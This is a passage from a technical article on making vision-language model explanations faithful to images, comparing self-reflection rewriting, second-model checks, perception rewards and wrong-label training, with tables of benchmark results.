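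Some evidence suggests that the critic could flag errors. Hendricks and colleagues also trained it on FOIL, a set of photo captions, some of which contain one wrong word. It correctly classified 87.0% of captions as right or wrong, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier system. It found the wrong word 73.7% of the time and replaced it correctly 49.6% of the time.

#### Rewriting a step that does not fit

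The self-reflection procedure from Uppaal and colleagues rewrites the faulty step instead of choosing among finished texts. A detector model finds the first description in the chain of reasoning that doesn't match the image. The original model, instructed to look at the image, rewrites that step in up to three attempts. It then continues from the new version, and the detector checks the rest.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, this greatly lowered the share of untrue descriptions (the Unfaithful Perception Rate). The effect on answers varied:

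| Model and benchmark | Untrue descriptions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |

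ThinkLite-VL and OpenVLThinker reason before they answer, so correcting a description can change the answer. Such corrections raised ThinkLite-VL's HallusionBench score by nine points. OpenVLThinker's descriptions improved as clearly, but it got nine more of the 300 MMVP questions wrong than before. In a model that answers first, rewriting the explanation would not change the class.

How well the procedure works depends on the detector. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own work on MMVP, untrue descriptions fell only to 6.5%, and accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, as the detector, untrue descriptions fell to 2.1%, but accuracy fell to 32.0%. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be somewhat too favorable, because a related model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged the results.

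The model also failed to correct many descriptions. The detector flagged 5,532 steps, and the model fixed 2,096 of them at the first attempt, 794 at the second and 425 at the third. The other 2,217, or 40%, were still wrong after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the visual knowledge to describe these details correctly. The procedure keeps the last attempt and moves on, but a system could instead tell the reader that this part of the explanation failed its check.

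### After generation: asking again or asking another model

A person who doubts a model's answer might ask it again. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (October 2026), Shi, Gan and Jiang compared this with asking a different model. The task was to click on a described button or menu item in a screenshot. For each of 260 screenshots, they measured the distance between two clicks and set the item aside if it exceeded 1.5% of the image's longer side.

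GPT-6.1 missed the target 23 times. These are the results of checking it in two ways:

| Who made the second click | Errors caught | Correct clicks also set aside | Errors among the remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 again | 4 of 23 | 7 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 14 of 23 | 23 | 4.0% |

Repeating the question caught few errors because GPT-6.1 tends to make the same mistake twice. Its second click matched the wrong first click 83% of the time, while Gemini's matched it 39% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that most invented objects reappear when the same model describes an image under a different prompt.

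Gemini's advantage is smaller than the 4 and 14 suggest, because it disagreed more often in general. In both rows, a little over a third of the items set aside were real errors. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the distance threshold so that both checks accepted 93.1% of the items, Gemini still caught more of the 23 errors than the repeat call did (9 versus 6), but these numbers are small.

Zooming in helped both the same model and a different model catch errors. After each model had clicked once, the researchers enlarged that part of the screenshot and asked again. GPT-6.1 then missed fewer targets. A repeat call to GPT-6.1 caught 50% of the remaining errors, and a call to the other model caught 70%. Zooming in helps even the same model because it provides new evidence, while a second call on the original screenshot mostly repeats the first answer.

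Disagreement between models does not show which answer is right. To choose, Shi and colleagues took clicks from three models, had a model score them, and compared the best candidates when the models disagreed. On 600 new screenshots, this procedure missed 56 targets, compared with 74 for a plain vote among the three models and 82 for GPT-6.1 with zooming. It corrected 34 of GPT-6.1's errors but made 8 of its correct answers wrong. It cost 2.7 cents per screenshot, about three times as much as GPT-6.1 alone.

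Rates measured for clicks may differ for classes such as species names. Two models can also share a misreading, as with "cirto" and "Grito". The checking model should receive only the image and the question, because it may simply agree if it also reads an explanation such as "painted bunting because it has a red belly". When Lee and colleagues added a false note to an X-ray, models abandoned most of their correct answers.

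Sometimes the model's output already contains the correct answer. In the same study, GPT-6.1 listed every shape in crowded artificial scenes and gave a total for each kind. In one scene, it listed all 173 shapes correctly but gave totals that added up to 188. It listed 20 of the 50 scenes perfectly, but gave wrong totals for 19 of those 20. Counting the listed shapes with a short program cut the counting errors of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 71 to 84%, without another call to the model. Similarly, when an explanation is right but its class is wrong, a program could work out the class from the described features. This would not help with a consistent wrong explanation, because the described features lead back to the wrong class.

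### In training: rewards for accurate perception

All these checks add work each time someone uses the system. Training moves most of the cost to the developer.

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. *Perception-R1* (2025) points out that this reward is a poor guide to perception, because a model can misread an image and still answer correctly. Its remedy is a second reward:

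1. Collect chains of reasoning that describe their images accurately.
2. Extract the visual facts from them as a reference.
3. Have a language model judge how well each new response agrees with those facts.
4. Add this score to the reward for a correct answer.

Vision-SR1, the method in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), separates describing an image from reasoning about it. The model being trained generates the reward for its own description, so the method doesn't need a separate judge. According to the paper, accuracy may sometimes rise because the model uses language shortcuts better, not because it perceives better. Another method, PAPO, adds a perception term to the training objective.

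*Faithful-MR1* (2026) trains the model's attention instead of its descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash first draws boxes around the parts of each training image that matter for the question, and training then proceeds in two stages.

In the first stage, the model produces a special token before it starts to reason, and a loss controls how much of that token's attention falls inside the boxes. If this share is s, the loss is

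−0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 0.8.

The second stage looks for the words that depend on the image by hiding the boxed regions, running the model again and measuring how much the prediction for each word changes. In a response about the swallow, hiding the wing should change the prediction for "brown" much more than for "because". The model earns an extra reward if the final answer is right and these sensitive words give at least about twice as much attention to the image as the other words do.

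On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 45.5% before training and 47.9% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. The first stage of *Faithful-MR1* raised the average to 49.2% and the second to 51.3%. The public Perception-R1 and Vision-SR1 models scored 49.8% and 49.0%, although they trained on different amounts of data. Training with *Faithful-MR1* requires the boxes and an extra run of the model for each response, but using the trained model takes no extra computation. On a test with ten variants of each problem, putting the most weight on attention made a smaller model less consistent than no attention training.

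Tian and colleagues found that rewarding attention to the image made almost no difference. *Faithful-MR1* may have got a better result because it rewards attention only at words that depend on the image.

#### Describing the image and using the description

A model can describe an image correctly and then fail to use that description. In one geometry problem, Vision-SR1 correctly read an angle as 55° and later used 125° for the same angle. To measure this, *Faithful-MR1* compares models on 788 problems whose information is all in the picture. Gemini 3 Flash listed the facts needed for each problem, then judged which facts each response stated correctly and which of those it then used.

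| Model | Facts stated correctly | Stated facts then used | Both | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as released | 65.2% | 63.3% | 41% | 26.5% |
| Vision-R1 | 70.2% | 54.3% | 38% | 41.4% |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6% | 49.4% | 37% | 41.8% |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 41% | 45.1% |

The "Both" column is the product of the two columns before it. Vision-SR1 described the images best but did not use half of its correct facts, so rewarding good descriptions does not guarantee that the answer depends on them.

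The paper concludes that accuracy tracks how often a model uses the necessary facts more closely than how often it states them, but the table only weakly supports this. Faithful-MR1 and the released Qwen model both stated and used about 41% of the necessary facts, yet their accuracy differed by almost 19 points. Most of that difference must have come from something these measures do not capture, such as better mathematics.

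Perception rewards mainly help with prevention. They should make some wrong classes rarer, but they do not teach the model what to write after it has predicted one. In *Faithful-MR1*, a response with a wrong answer never receives the attention reward, even if it describes the image accurately.

### In training: examples with a wrong label

The most direct way to teach a generator to report a mismatch is to train it on mismatches. An engineer could pair a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting" and use this target text: "The label does not fit. The wing is brown, the breast is white and there is no red on the belly."

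Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training Qwen on questions paired with unsuitable images. The training more than halved the unsupported answers Qwen gave when shown a wrong image from the same domain. The phrase critic's training on flipped attributes is also related, but the critic scores explanations rather than writing them.

Neither experiment measures how an explainer responds to its own classifier's mistakes. These mistakes are probably harder to recognise than random label swaps, because classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike. The wrong labels should therefore come from the classifier's actual errors on images it has not trained on.

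A generator trained on more wrong labels catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the details of a photograph are ten times as likely if the label is wrong as if it is right. A generator trained on 16% wrong labels starts with odds of 16 to 84 that the label is wrong, and after using the details it reports a mismatch with a probability of 66%. One trained on 50% wrong labels does so with a probability of 91%. If the photograph is too blurred to help either way, the two generators report a mismatch in 16% and 50% of cases. Ahmed and colleagues' model made a similar trade-off when it declined to answer for many correct images.

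If a single model writes both the class and the explanation, its training text for a swallow image would begin with the wrong class, "painted bunting", and then correct it. The loss should exclude those words, or the model will also learn to misclassify swallows.

### Which methods correct the class?

| Method | Can it change a wrong class? | What happens if the class stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on several candidates | Yes, if the generator weighs them against the image | The text can name the alternative |
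| Abstaining | No, but it withholds the class | Confident errors get through |
| Residual Visual Decoding, CAVR | Only if the class comes later in the text | Some details may fit the image better |
| FaithAct, self-reflection | Only if the class comes later in the text | The details fit better and may still seem to support the class |
| Phrase critic | No | The text is the best available case for the wrong class |
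| Second model | Yes, if another step chooses between the answers | A disagreement can serve as a warning |
| Perception rewards | Yes, by making some errors rarer | The model has not learned to report the mismatch |
| Wrong labels in training | Yes, if the target text names the right class | The text reports the mismatch |

Methods that only improve the text can still help catch a wrong class if engineers also check whether the text supports the class. This check is nearly useless on its own, but it becomes more informative once the text follows the image.

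With the invented pass rates from the section on measurement (90% for right classes and 40% for wrong ones) and a classifier that is right 84% of the time, flagging the explanations that fail would catch 60% of the wrong classes but also flag 10% of the right ones. The class would be wrong for 53% of the flagged images, compared with 16% of all images. The method would work only if the correction step allowed the text to contradict the label. The phrase critic does not allow this, because it chooses among sentences written to support the label.
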